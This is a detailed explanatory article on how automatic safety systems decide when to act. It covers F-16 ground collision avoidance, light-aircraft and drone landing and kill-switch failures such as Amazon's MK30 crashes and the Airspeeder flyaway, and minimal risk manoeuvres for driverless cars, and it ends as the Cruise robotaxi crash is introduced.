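Lewis spun out of control while its only crew was resting. A fighter pilot can also be unable to respond, even while sitting at the controls. Hard turns can cause a blackout by draining blood from the brain, and *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (Altunkaya and Özkol, 2025) cites research that puts the total incapacitation at 28 seconds. Other pilots lose track of which way is up, or watch a target and fail to notice the hillside behind it. When a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground in one of these states, the military calls it controlled flight into terrain. It accounts for 75 percent of F-16 fatalities, according to the US Air Force Research Laboratory's web page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*.

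An unconscious pilot can't respond to a cockpit warning, so the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) flies the recovery itself. It activates at almost the last moment when a recovery would still work, and its safe mode lasts only seconds.

### From projected path to hand-back

*Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014) divides automatic ground collision avoidance into five steps. The software uses the navigation system to locate the aircraft on a stored digital terrain map. It projects the aircraft's path over the map, extracts a profile of the ground nearby and compares the two. If the path comes too close to the ground, the software flies a recovery and returns control to the pilot once the danger has passed.

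Auto GCAS projects the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery began at that instant, and activates only when that path would barely clear the terrain plus a margin for errors. This prevents many false trips. A trigger based on the current path would interrupt every practice bombing run, because any dive extended in a straight line ends at the ground, even when the pilot has ample time to pull out. When the system activates, it rolls the aircraft until its wings are level and pulls up at 5 g, which makes the pilot feel five times their normal weight. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes two chevrons on the head-up display that move toward each other as the takeover approaches, so an alert pilot can see it coming.

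The system resets once the terrain is clear, so a pilot who has blacked out may get control back while still unconscious. By then the aircraft is no longer heading for the ground. The software keeps projecting recoveries, so a second descent can trigger another recovery.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* describes a rescue in which a pilot from an allied country lost consciousness during a training manoeuvre and the aircraft rolled upright and recovered. The pilot later met the engineers and test pilots responsible for the system in an auditorium named after Major Aaron George, a test pilot who died with a photographer in a controlled flight into terrain in 2001. Their jet did not have the system, and the squadron's commander said it could have saved them, according to Air Force Reserve Command.

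### Why not interfering ranks above preventing the crash

Lyons and colleagues list the designers' three requirements in order of priority. The system must first do no harm to the pilot or aircraft, second not impede the mission, and third avoid collisions with terrain, even though avoiding them is its purpose.

The argument for this order comes from experience with the warning systems that preceded Auto GCAS. *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria* (Huffman, Skoog and colleagues, 1998) reported that pilots quickly learned to ignore false warnings or switched the systems off. Niedober and colleagues cite a 2005–06 Defense Department analysis, which found that the rate of controlled flight into terrain had not changed despite numerous ground warning systems.

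Pilots can also switch off Auto GCAS, and because real emergencies are rare, even a modest false-trip rate gives them a reason to. If crashes are spread evenly over flying time, a system that could prevent 98 percent of them but is on only half the time saves fewer aircraft than one that could prevent 90 percent and is always on.

In practice, designers treat the ranking as a set of limits. They first fix how much harm and interference they will accept, then prevent as many crashes as they can within those limits. Taken literally, the ranking would favour a system that never fired. FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, written for an open-source effort to bring the technology to small aircraft, describes one example. The software inhibits itself if it can't verify the aircraft's attitude, because a recovery from a misjudged attitude could pull the aircraft into the ground.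 When a similar protective rule disabled the Lewis spacecraft's thrusters, nothing was left to control it. An inhibited Auto GCAS normally leaves a pilot flying, no worse off than without the system, but if the pilot is unconscious, the inhibition amounts to a missed trip.

### A worked dive

An aircraft diving at 30 degrees towards flat ground at 200 metres per second loses about 137 metres while levelling out if it recovers with 4 g of net turning acceleration (about 39 m/s²). Its path is an arc with a radius of 200²/39.2, or 1,020 metres, so the height lost is 1,020 × (1 − cos 30°). The F-16's 5 g pull produces roughly this net acceleration, because about 1 g supports the aircraft's weight.

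The aircraft is descending at 100 metres per second, so it loses another 50 metres in the half-second before the pull takes effect, and the trigger has to fire at 187 metres. Firing one second earlier adds 100 metres of height but also causes a false trip in every dive from which the pilot would have pulled out during that second.

No fixed height would work as a threshold. At the same speed and acceleration, the aircraft loses 510 metres recovering from a 60-degree dive but only 4 metres recovering from a 5-degree descent. A trigger set at 510 metres would protect an aircraft in the steep dive but prevent ordinary low flying.

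The example leaves out several things that the real software has to allow for. An F-16 that is banked or upside down must roll before it can pull up, and it keeps descending while it rolls. The acceleration takes time to build, the aircraft's speed changes during the pull, and wind shifts its path. If the ground rises ahead, levelling out isn't enough. Both the map and the aircraft's measured position also contain errors.

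### A budget of a second and a half

The developers measured in flight how early a recovery can start before pilots object. Earlier work had judged false trips by height above the ground, but in 1997 an American team working with Sweden used time instead. Pilots flew towards terrain under different conditions and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety at that moment, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to.

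Niedober and colleagues report that pilots accepted a recovery if it was aggressive, using much of the aircraft's available manoeuvrability, and timely, beginning no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment when an aggressive recovery would still miss the ground. The developers called this interval the nuisance budget. It has to allow for every error in the terrain map, the measured position and the predicted recovery.

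In the worked dive, the aircraft descends 150 metres in 1.5 seconds. A half-second lag that the software failed to predict would use up a third of that distance. With a gentler pull of 2 g net acceleration, the aircraft would lose 273 metres during the recovery instead of 137, so the recovery would have to start almost 1.4 seconds sooner. Gentle automatic recoveries annoy pilots because they know that they could have waited longer and pulled harder.

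Flight tests also determined the manoeuvre, with pilots judging whether the roll and pull were aggressive enough. The first version of the system, in 1984, worked in only part of the F-16's range of flight conditions. It relied on a radar altimeter, which measures the height above the ground directly below but cannot detect a ridge ahead. Developers introduced the stored map between 1990 and 1992 and tested a version for the full range of conditions in 1998. A large test programme from 2008 to 2010 then prepared the system for production.

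Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots about what made them trust the automatic ground collision avoidance system. The pilots cared most that it avoided false alarms. They also valued its reliability in tests, the warning from the chevrons, and a manoeuvre that matched their own training. These were professional testers who had seen the system work many times, so their answers may not apply to a squadron pilot who first meets it in an emergency. Lyons and colleagues also warn that pilots may trust the system too much, fly more aggressively and use the chevrons to judge how low they can go. The tests assumed that pilots would fly as they had before.

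### The F-16 record

In an Air Force thesis, *Multi-Path Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System for Performance Limited Aircraft*, Gahan (2019) credits automatic ground collision avoidance with saving eight lives and seven aircraft between 2014 and 2018. Altunkaya and Özkol give the same totals up to 2019. AFRL's latest count is 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved since September 2014. The system has also been on the F-35 since 2019, where it relies on GPS and a stored terrain map, according to AFRL.

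Classifying an event as a save depends partly on judging what would have happened without the system. This is easy when the pilot was unconscious in a steep dive, and harder when the pilot might have noticed the ground a moment later. AFRL's claim that the system can prevent 98 percent of such crashes is also an estimate. Lyons and colleagues describe the figure as the share of historical incidents that the designers aimed to prevent.

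The FAA VAIL Project reports that the F-16 had no controlled flight into terrain in the more than eight years after installation. If so, no missed trip ended in such a crash during that time. The claim depends on how investigators classify accidents, and the project notes that military and civil definitions differ. The crash record also does not show how often the system tripped falsely in service.

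### Light aircraft over Los Angeles

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has sponsored studies of whether a similar system could protect small private aircraft. The studies used software that NASA had designed mainly for uncrewed aircraft and then adapted. A light aircraft climbs much more poorly than a fighter, but it flies slowly enough to turn tightly. The software therefore projects three escape paths: a climbing turn to the left, a straight climb and a climbing turn to the right. It activates when the last safe one is about to become unsafe, and flies that path.

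The trigger fires only when all three projections predict a collision. This reduces false trips, because a ridge straight ahead is not an emergency while the aircraft has room to turn. It also makes the aircraft's safety depend on the accuracy of the last projection to predict a collision. All three projections use the same map and position estimate, so an error in either is a common-cause failure.

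Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025) tested for false trips and missed trips separately in *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA’s Expandable Vehicle Autonomy*. To test for false trips, they used data from real flights by Cessna 172s, a common four-seat trainer, around Van Nuys airport in Los Angeles. The aircraft broadcast their position, height and speed about once a second. The researchers filled in the moments between broadcasts, estimated the bank angle and other missing quantities, and ran the result through the software to see when it would have taken control.

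The data covered 8,241 flight segments and 3,377 hours from January to April 2021. The software would have activated 6,757 times, or about twice an hour, with at least one activation in 34 percent of the segments. The great majority of activations occurred close to runways, where a takeover by the software could be dangerous, often during touch-and-go practice, in which a pilot lands and immediately takes off again.

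To prevent such activations, this version already stored a rectangle around each recorded runway and suppressed the trigger inside it. In the March data, switching this suppression off raised the share of segments with an activation from 34 to 60 percent and the number of activations from 1,819 to 3,482. With suppression on, many of the remaining activations happened just outside the rectangles.

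Some activations came from faulty data rather than the software. Position errors made an aircraft on the runway appear to be beside it, and fewer than 1 percent of the runs contained false sudden drops in recorded height. Hook and colleagues still count the position errors as false trips, because a system on board would have used the same faulty GPS reading. They judged several activations on one training flight to be warranted, because the pilot was practising emergency landings away from any runway. The 34 percent figure for unneeded activations is therefore approximate, but these corrections are too small to make this version of the software acceptable.

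### Sixty thousand simulated flights

None of the recorded flights ended in a crash, so Hook and colleagues could not use them to test whether the system would prevent one. They instead simulated 64,493 flights over a region of southern California that is flat in the north and mountainous in the south, choosing the starting position, speed, bank angle and wind at random. One autopilot flew the simulated Cessna, often straight at the ground, and a second took over when the trigger fired.

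The trigger fired in 49,804 flights, and 771 of these still ended in a crash, a protection rate of 98.45 percent. Those 771 count as missed trips even though the trigger fired. Many of the crashes happened close to the speed at which the wing stops producing enough lift, or in steep mountains, where the aircraft could not climb fast enough. The researchers report no case in which the trigger failed to fire when it should have, apart from one they excluded because the aircraft started too close to the terrain. They also excluded starts in which the trigger was already active, so the simulation did not cover a system switched on during an emergency.

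Every simulated aircraft carried one 180-pound pilot and the same amount of fuel, divided evenly between the wings. In separate tests, the path predictions were less accurate for heavier and unevenly loaded aircraft. In turns with a 30-knot wind, the aircraft strayed up to 200 feet (61 metres) beyond the allowed error. The 98.45 percent figure therefore applies to a lightly loaded Cessna, and a fully loaded one might do worse.

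In the simulation, the software chose the right-hand turn in 84 percent of activations and the left-hand turn in 15 percent. With random headings over the same ground, it should choose the two about equally often, so the imbalance probably comes from the software or its model of the aircraft. Left turns also had the lowest protection rate, 96.61 percent, and their predicted paths were less accurate in the earlier tests.

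Most simulated recoveries cleared the ground by more than the software's 50-foot (15-metre) margin, so the trigger was firing earlier than necessary. This is consistent with the many false trips in the recorded flights.

*14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) reports few false trips in 53 test flights with another version of the NASA software, including flights near airports. The flights lasted 61.3 hours, in which the rate from the Los Angeles data would have produced about 120 activations. The different software version, the test aircraft's real attitude sensors, or the use of pilots who were not students flying repeated circuits could explain the gap. The trial was also short. Even with no false trips, 61 hours of flight would show with 95 percent confidence only that they occur less than once in about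 20 hours. LeClair and colleagues doubt that flight or simulator tests alone can establish failure rates, and call for large numbers of randomised simulations.

### Why the tuning did not carry over

Fighter pilots deliberately fly low over open country, and designers tuned military systems to tolerate this. Most light aircraft come close to the ground only to take off and land. On a typical three-degree approach at 65 knots, a small aircraft descends at about 1.75 metres per second, so it is below 15 metres for about the last nine seconds before touchdown. Without a signal that the aircraft is landing, software with a 15-metre margin is likely to trip falsely on every approach.

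In an aircraft with retractable wheels, lowering them indicates that the pilot is about to land. LeClair and colleagues mention an interlock that uses this signal, but it also prevents the system from stopping a crash while the wheels are down. The Cessna 172 normally has fixed wheels, so the software has to infer a landing from a list of runways. The list fails when GPS places the aircraft slightly to one side, or when the pilot uses a strip that isn't on it.

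The 1.5-second time budget may not suit civilian pilots either. Niedober and colleagues argue that it holds for all aircraft because the calculated recovery already accounts for each aircraft's performance. But the test pilots who set it were alert and expecting the ground. For a disoriented civilian pilot, LeClair and colleagues consider it acceptable to activate the system 4 to 10 seconds before the last possible moment. Such an early trigger leaves more room for error, but its conditions are also met more often in ordinary flying.

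LeClair and colleagues propose limits on how often a civil system may fail in different ways. They would allow one ordinary false trip per 1,000 flight hours in cruise at least 1,000 feet above mountainous ground, and up to one per ten hours in continuous low flying. The Los Angeles rate was twenty times the low-flying limit, although it came mostly from landings and take-offs. The proposed limits are stricter for activations that create a risk of collision where none existed, at one per 10,000 hours near airports and one per 100,000 in cruise.

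They also use a risk ratio, the number of collisions with the system divided by the number without it. If 100 collisions would happen without the system, and it fails to prevent ten and causes five new ones, the ratio is 0.15. That is a large improvement overall, but the crews in the five new collisions would have landed safely without the system. Strictly limiting these induced collisions is the civil equivalent of putting "do no harm" first.

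### Designs that fire less often

Hook and colleagues suggest replacing the runway rectangles with a set distance from the nearest airstrip, inside which the trigger does not activate. This would remove many of the false trips they found, but it would also leave pilots unprotected when they are about to hit a hill near the airport. It would not prevent false trips at unrecorded strips.

Giving the software more escape paths to choose from avoids some of that trade-off. Gahan's system for large, less agile aircraft projected five paths, up to 12.5 times a second, and activated only when all five would hit the terrain with a 200-foot margin added. It then flew the path with the longest time to impact. In flight tests on a modified Learjet, the system showed no tendency to activate falsely. Its 30-second path predictions were less accurate than the specification required, but at the fastest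 update rate the aircraft still cleared the terrain in every case tested. Frequent updates probably helped because each new prediction started from the aircraft's actual position, so old errors didn't accumulate.

Altunkaya and Özkol use a control barrier function instead of predicting the aircraft's path. The function is a quantity that must stay above zero for the aircraft to be safe. Let h be the height above the ground minus a safety margin. In its simplest form, the method requires h″ + k₁h′ + k₀h ≥ 0, where h′ is the rate of climb, h″ is the upward acceleration, and k₁ and k₀ are constants. The lower the aircraft is and the faster it descends, the harder it must pull up.

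With fixed constants, such a rule can intervene far too early. In the 30-degree dive, h′ is −100 metres per second. With the invented values k₁ = 1 and k₀ = 0.25, the rule takes effect at 400 metres, although a full pull-up needs only 137 metres. Altunkaya and Özkol therefore adjust the rule to the aircraft's pitch, bank and speed, so that it intervenes late and forcefully. A second set of barriers keeps the recovery within the aircraft's limits.

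In simulation, their method saved an F-16 in 849 of 850 random dives. They report no false trips, by which they mean that recoveries used the full control available and came down to the safety margin without crossing it. But those trials started in dives, so they did not test ordinary landings, where the Los Angeles study found most of its false trips.

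## Drones and the decision to cut power

Collision-avoidance software on a light aircraft has to infer whether the pilot is about to land, while a drone's software has to establish that the drone has already landed before it stops the motors. Propellers that keep turning on the ground can injure the person who comes to collect the drone, but a hovering drone will fall if they stop.

### Two MK30s that had not landed

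Amazon's MK30 delivery drone takes off vertically on six propellers and then cruises on wings. It weighs about 78 pounds (35 kilograms), according to the FAA. On 16 December 2024, Amazon was testing new MK30 software at its range in Pendleton, Oregon. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), which carries Bloomberg reporting, describes two crashes that day. Shortly before 10 a.m., in light rain, one drone dropped its package at a dummy house, flew back to an asphalt pad and began to land. At 217 feet (66 metres), the software cut power to all six propellers and the drone fell. Four minutes later, a second MK30 lost power in the same way, 183 feet (56 metres) above the taxiway.

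The drones measured their height with lidar, which bounces laser pulses off the ground. Faulty lidar readings met the software's condition for a completed landing, so it shut down the motors as designed. According to documents Bloomberg reviewed from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, a software update had made the lidar more prone to errors in rain. DroneDJ (2025) describes the update as making the sensors more sensitive.

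The accounts conflict on the weather. FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* says the NTSB's final report recorded no rain in the area that day. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* reproduces the NTSB's finding of probable cause for one of the crashes, "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", which does not mention rain. The evidence is therefore stronger for the update as a cause than for the rain. If there was no rain, the fault was broader than Bloomberg's account suggests, and testing the repair only in wet weather could miss part of it.

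Test ranges exist partly to find such faults. But both drones were the same model on the same range on the same morning, so whatever caused one lidar to misread was likely to affect the other. The two crashes were a common-cause failure, and four minutes was too short to diagnose the first.

### The switches Amazon removed

The MK30's predecessor, the MK27, had two squat switches as well as lidar to detect a landing. These metal prongs stuck out of its underside, and the ground pushed them in at touchdown. One of Bloomberg's anonymous sources said that the MK27 confirmed a landing only if two of these three sensors agreed. Under that rule, a lidar that falsely indicated the ground at 66 metres would not have confirmed a landing, because neither switch would have been pushed in.

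The switches also detected contact directly, whereas lidar measures only distance. Mud or ice could have jammed both switches, which would then have outvoted a correct lidar reading, but a single bad lidar reading would not have stopped the motors in flight.

It is unclear why Amazon removed the switches. Another of Bloomberg's sources suggested a link to how the drones deliver packages. Amazon designed the MK27 to be able to land in customers' gardens, while the MK30 drops packages from about 13 feet (4 metres), but the MK30 still has to land at its base after each trip.

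Amazon's spokesperson, Kate Kudrna, called Bloomberg's reporting misleading. She said it was irresponsible to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented a past accident, and that Amazon had found ways to replicate the removed sensors. According to Kudrna, the drone now uses several sensor inputs, so one errant lidar reading can no longer cause an accident. The FAA approved Amazon's changes, including changes to the altitude sensing, on 12 March 2025.

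Kudrna declined to describe how the new inputs work, and their value depends on what they measure. Dust in front of the lidar might also interfere with a downward-facing camera, but it would not affect a barometer, which estimates height from air pressure.

### Injecting a false height

Amazon described its testing in an article published while the fleet was out of service in early 2025. By then, the MK30 had made 5,166 test flights totalling 1,300 hours. In one fault-injection test, engineers use software to stop a motor in flight and check that the drone can still return to its launch site. In another, they disable the main flight computer to check that a backup takes over. They repeat both tests in horizontal and vertical flight, just after launch and at the moment of delivery.

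Both tests remove a component that the drone needs. The article describes no test in which a sensor keeps working but reports a false height, although Amazon may run such tests without publicising them. A false reading can be harder to handle than a dead sensor, because the software may have no sign that anything is wrong. An engineer can easily test this in simulation by setting the lidar height to zero while the drone is at 60 metres, leaving everything else normal and watching the motors. The simulation does not have to model rain, because the test covers how the software responds to a bad reading, whatever caused it. If one bad reading was enough to stop the motors, a single run would have exposed the problem.

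Flight hours are a poor substitute for this test. An update that changes how the software interprets lidar data also changes the trigger, so only flights made since the update are evidence of how the current trigger behaves.

Amazon also reported in its article that dust in Phoenix could interfere with an altitude sensor and, in extremely rare cases, give the drone a wrong position relative to the ground. The company wrote that it had never had "an actual safety issue" with the sensor. It presumably meant the effect of dust on customer flights, because two MK30s had already crashed at Pendleton after false altitude readings.

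### When the sensors disagree

If one sensor indicates the ground and another indicates open air, the software should normally keep the motors running until the sensors agree that the drone has landed. This delays some genuine shutdowns, but a few more seconds of idling on the pad does little harm if people stay clear, whereas a drone that loses power at 66 metres cannot recover.

The software can also check whether a reading is physically possible. A drone descending at three metres per second takes 22 seconds to come down from 66 metres, so a height reading that drops to zero within one second must be wrong. This check would miss an error that grew at about the rate of a normal descent.

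A stronger check is to reduce the thrust slightly before cutting it, for example to 80 percent of the drone's weight for half a second. If the drone is in the air, its accelerometer then reads 0.8 g, because only the propellers are holding it up. On the ground it still reads 1 g, because the ground supports the rest of the weight. A flying drone would drop about 25 centimetres during the check. Gusts would disturb the reading, so the software might have to repeat the check, but it doesn't depend on the lidar.

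The MK30 has a safe mode for trouble in flight, which Amazon calls a safe contingent landing. According to FLYING, the drone switches to vertical flight, scans the surroundings for a clear spot and lands there. This works for bad weather or an obstacle, but it is poorly suited to a faulty height reading, because the drone still has to decide whether it is on the ground.

Leaving the motors powered has risks too. On 21 February 2025, Amazon tested a contingent landing at Pendleton by placing a cart in the delivery area and flying another drone above an MK30, which descended to avoid it. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025), the MK30 struck the cart and came to rest on the ground, then made an unplanned vertical climb, began to oscillate and crashed. The NTSB attributed the accident to the drone's failure to stay clear of the cart and did not explain the climb,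 which may have been unrelated to landing detection. Still, anyone who had walked up to the drone when it came to rest would have been in danger.

### A kill switch that did nothing

On 4 July 2019, a stop command to the Alauda Airspeeder Mk II, a 95-kilogram, battery-powered quadcopter, failed at Goodwood Aerodrome in southern England. Its Australian maker was demonstrating the drone, a three-quarter-size version of a planned racing aircraft, to about 200 guests. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) investigated and published its account in *Alauda Airspeeder Mk II* (2021).

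About 65 seconds after take-off, the aircraft stopped responding to its pilot. He told a colleague, who operated the kill switch, but it had no effect. The aircraft climbed for more than four minutes to about 8,000 feet (2,400 metres) and entered airspace where airliners wait to land at Gatwick. Then its battery ran down and it fell into a field 40 metres from occupied houses. Nobody was hurt.

The control link had failed, probably because of radio interference or a fault in the on-board control system. As designed, the flight controller then levelled the aircraft and held the last throttle setting. The company preferred this to an immediate crash because the pilot might regain the link. It stated in its safety documents that the aircraft would gradually lose height and crash-land, but did not mention that this would happen only when the battery ran down, after up to eight minutes of flight.

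The kill switch was meant to handle this case. It had its own battery and used a different radio frequency from the flight controls. On command, it opened a relay that cut power to the flight controller, and the motors would then stop because they were no longer receiving instructions. But the switch's circuit board sat in the same box as the flight controller, so one hard impact could damage both. The company had moved that box from its other Airspeeder after a hard landing the day before, without inspecting it in detail.

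The relay was wired to stay closed if the kill switch lost power, so that a fault in the switch would not bring down a healthy aircraft. As a result, a dead kill switch had no noticeable effect. The radio link to the switch ran only one way, so the crew could not see whether the switch was still receiving. The on-board half was a prototyping board with loose jumper wires, and a failure in any one of them could disable it. To trigger the switch, a person on the ground had to type a command into a laptop, with the transmitter hanging from its USB cable.

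The crew tested the switch before take-off and it cut power, but they tested it at close range, with the motors stationary and no vibration. The day before, the company had carried the control box to the edges of the flying area to check the flight-control radio's signal. It never tested the kill switch's range, and it did not test either radio with the box inside the aluminium frame. The AAIB could not establish why the switch failed. Investigators found its relay and a power lead detached from the board, possibly because of the crash. After they reattached both parts, the switch worked every time.

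The company's safety assessment rated radio failure "improbable" and listed the kill switch as a protection against it. The assessment did not cover what would happen if the switch failed as well.

### Stopping when the link is lost

Even a working switch might have cut the power too late. The UK's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) had limited the Airspeeder to a height of 20 metres and a speed of 11 metres per second. At those limits, an aircraft that loses power falls for about two seconds and travels 22 metres horizontally. The safety zone beside the flying area was 45 metres wide. That left 23 metres, or 2.1 seconds of flight, for the pilot to notice the loss of control and speak, and for his colleague to type a command. European guidance published later that year assumes a reaction time of two seconds. The company's written procedure was slower still, because spotters had to check for people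 below while the pilot tried to regain the link.

The aircraft also broke its speed limit, reaching up to 25 metres per second. At that speed and a height of 20 metres, it would have travelled about 50 metres after losing power. Heading for the spectators from the edge of the flying area, it could have reached their viewing platform if the switch had worked one second late.

The AAIB concluded that it would have been safer to cut the power automatically as soon as the link failed. It also preferred a relay that opens when the kill switch loses power. Both changes would prevent some missed trips but cause some false ones, since a loose wire or a brief loss of signal could bring down a working aircraft. The AAIB accepted this because the aircraft would fall into an area cleared of people. A designer could avoid some false trips by making the software wait for the signal to return before it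 cuts the power. At the permitted speed, it could wait up to two seconds and still keep the wreckage inside the safety zone, but at 25 metres per second it would have no time to wait.

This reasoning depends on what is below the aircraft. In its first report to the CAA, the company said the crew had not used the kill switch because the aircraft was over the crowd. The chief pilot later confirmed that events had gone differently, but the difficulty is real. A timer that cuts power when the link fails will do so whether the aircraft is over a crowd or an empty runway. The Airspeeder had no satellite positioning, so its software could not check whether it was still over the cleared area.

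### A parachute disabled by the stop command

At Coventry on 25 March 2025, a 39-kilogram Phoenix Wings Orca drone carried out a stop command that nobody meant to send. The crew was flying it between a farm and a field beside a hospital to prepare for a demonstration. The main pilot controlled it from a computer several miles away, while a safety pilot at the hospital held a second controller that could arm or disarm the motors, take over manually or end the flight in an emergency. The two pilots kept their settings matched over the radio.

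On the sixth flight, the Orca took off from the farm while the safety pilot's controller was still set to disarm, most likely left that way after the previous landing. According to AAIB's *PW Orca* (2025), the setting took effect only when the drone came within range of that controller, about halfway along the route, and the motors stopped at 60 metres. The same event disabled the drone's emergency parachute. The drone stalled and fell into a wood open to the public, about 250 metres from an outdoor activity centre.

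The AAIB attributed the accident to the mismatched setting combined with a software bug. The pilots' checklist did not require one of them to read out the switch position and the other to confirm it. Five successful flights in about an hour may also have made a mismatch easier to overlook. In comments on the AAIB report, CHIRP, a British confidential safety reporting programme, called the link between motor power and the parachute a coding fault that quality control should have found.

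Disarming the motors after a landing and ending a flight in an emergency need different safeguards, even though both stop the propellers. The software should accept a routine disarm command only when it has good evidence that the drone has landed, and it should ignore a switch position left over from an earlier flight. This protection relies on the kind of landing detection that failed on the MK30. An emergency command has to work whatever the sensors indicate, so it should require a deliberate action that can't result from leaving a switch in the wrong position. It should also release the parachute, because the drone needs it once the motors stop.

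Testing each controller separately would not have revealed the Coventry fault. The important test is to bring a flying drone into range of a second controller whose settings conflict with those of the first. Engineers can reproduce these conditions in simulation or on a drone with its propellers removed, then check both the motors and the parachute.

### Rules for a drone that falls

European drone rules, which the UK also adopted, took effect on 31 December 2020. As the AAIB describes them, drones in the lowest-risk category, which weigh less than 25 kilograms, must not intentionally fly over uninvolved people if they can strike with 80 joules of energy. An MK30 would reach that energy after falling 23 centimetres. From 66 metres, ignoring air resistance, it would hit the ground with about 23,000 joules. The AAIB put the Airspeeder's impact at 24,800 joules.

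A parachute greatly reduces this energy but often leaves it above the 80-joule limit. A 35-kilogram drone descending under a parachute at six metres per second would still land with 630 joules. It would have to descend at about two metres per second to meet the limit. Operators of heavy drones therefore also need to keep people out of the area below.

Under the same rules, heavier or riskier flights need authorisation based on a risk assessment. The AAIB objected that restricting a drone to a cleared area protects nobody if nothing guarantees it will stay there. The rules set no build or reliability standards for a drone of the Airspeeder's size, and CAA guidance did not require safety systems such as an automatic return or a parachute. The CAA had approved the Goodwood flights without inspecting the aircraft.

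The AAIB recommended reliability standards for every drone able to strike with more than 80 joules of energy, and a minimum standard for the safety systems of drones that need authorisation. It also recommended that operators whose safety systems depend on a radio link give the CAA a survey of radio conditions where they plan to fly. At Goodwood, such a survey would have had to cover the kill switch's radio link.

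## The Cruise robotaxi that moved after a crash, and the rules for stopping a driverless car

A car that loses power can stop in the path of other traffic, so engineers plan how a driverless car should reach a stable stop, which they call its minimal risk condition. They call the driving that takes it there a minimal risk manoeuvre. On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and stopped. It then began a minimal risk manoeuvre while she was underneath it.

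### What starts the manoeuvre, and where it can end

ISO's *Intelligent transport systems — Minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) for automated driving* (ISO 23793-1, 2024) gives three examples of events that lead to such a manoeuvre: part of the car or its driving software fails; the car is about to leave the conditions its designers built it for, such as a particular type of road or weather; or a person who is supposed to take over on request doesn't do so. The third case applies only to Level 3 cars, which rely on a human as backup. A robotaxi is a Level 4 car and has to reach its minimal risk condition by itself.

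Under the standard, a temporary stop within the car's design conditions does not count as a minimal risk manoeuvre. Once a minimal risk manoeuvre starts, the software may not return to normal driving by itself, which is a stricter reset rule than many warehouse trucks have. Collision avoidance keeps running during the manoeuvre, so a car that is pulling over should still brake for a cyclist.

ISO left the trigger out of the standard because the industry had not agreed on how to classify the many cases that can start a manoeuvre. A car could therefore meet every requirement for how to stop and still begin stopping at the wrong time or for the wrong reason.

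In a straight stop, the simplest manoeuvre, the car only brakes. In an in-lane stop, it also steers to follow its lane. In the third type, it leaves traffic and stops on the shoulder. *Minimum Risk Maneuver Strategy for Automated Driving System* (2026), a paper from Keio University in Japan, describes a conservative intended order, in which a car should prefer the shoulder to its lane but should generally not switch to a more complex manoeuvre once it has begun a simpler one.

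The standard calls for the safest stop the car can achieve, even if it isn't the quickest, and allows the car to break traffic rules to make that stop. The Keio paper cites an older UN regulation on automated lane keeping, under which an emergency manoeuvre is a controlled stop in the current lane, braking at 4 m/s² or harder if safety requires it. Under the EU's Regulation 2022/1426, a car with failing brakes or steering must plan its manoeuvre around its remaining performance.

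### Why "minimal" risk may not be acceptable

Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that a minimal risk condition is only a stable stop meant to reduce the risk of a crash, and that the risk need not be minimal in any objective sense. The definition comes from J3016, the engineering society SAE's document on the levels of driving automation, whose stated scope excludes safety.

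A commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society also identifies a logical problem. J3016 allows the condition to vary with the type of failure and the surroundings. If the condition is the best state a given system can reach at the time, every system always reaches it, however badly designed. A Level 3 car that can only stop in its lane would then qualify as Level 4.

The commentary proposes two terms instead. The *attainable* condition is what the car can reach with its driving system in its current state. The *expected* condition is what the car should reach given the road and the rest of the vehicle, assuming the driving system has no faults. If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, both may be a stop in the lane, because no driver could do better. If a collision with a deer destroys the sensors the car needs to find a clear path to the shoulder, the attainable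 condition is still a stop in the lane, but the expected condition is a stop on the shoulder. The driving system has failed in this case because the car can't reach the expected condition.

This distinction gives a regulator a standard to measure against. It also requires a boundary between the driving system and the rest of the vehicle, which is hard to draw, according to the commentary. A brake actuator, for instance, could belong to either.

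### One fault on two roads

Suppose a car that drives on the right loses all the sensors covering its right side. Its other sensors still cover the areas ahead, behind and to the left.

On a motorway at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), an in-lane stop at 4 m/s² takes 7.5 seconds and about 113 metres, and leaves the car standing in a live lane. A driver approaching at the same speed, who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 m/s², needs 120 metres to stop. If that driver comes round a bend and first sees the car from 100 metres away, they will hit it. The shoulder is a much safer place to stop, but to reach it the car has to cross a strip of road it can't see.

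On a city street at 8 metres per second (29 km/h), the same braking stops the car in two seconds and 8 metres, and a driver behind needs about 17 metres to stop. A rear-end collision at that speed would have a fourteenth of the energy of one at motorway speed. Pulling over to the right might also mean crossing a bicycle lane. So for the same fault, reaching the shoulder may be worth some risk on a motorway, but stopping in the lane is probably better in town.

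The Keio researchers handle the motorway case by adding virtual objects to the car's model of the road, which represent hazards it may no longer detect. The car uses its remaining sensors to work out how soon it could hit something, and chooses its manoeuvre accordingly. This reduced the risk of collision in three simulated motorway scenarios with combinations of failed sensors. The method assumes that a failed sensor sends no data at all, so the software can identify the areas it can't sense. In San Francisco, no sensor had failed, and the software acted on the wrong location for the pedestrian.

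### San Francisco, 2 October 2023

Cruise (2024) filed the results of two investigations of the crash with a California regulator. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined how the company had dealt with officials. The engineering consultancy Exponent examined the car and reported its findings in a technical annex.

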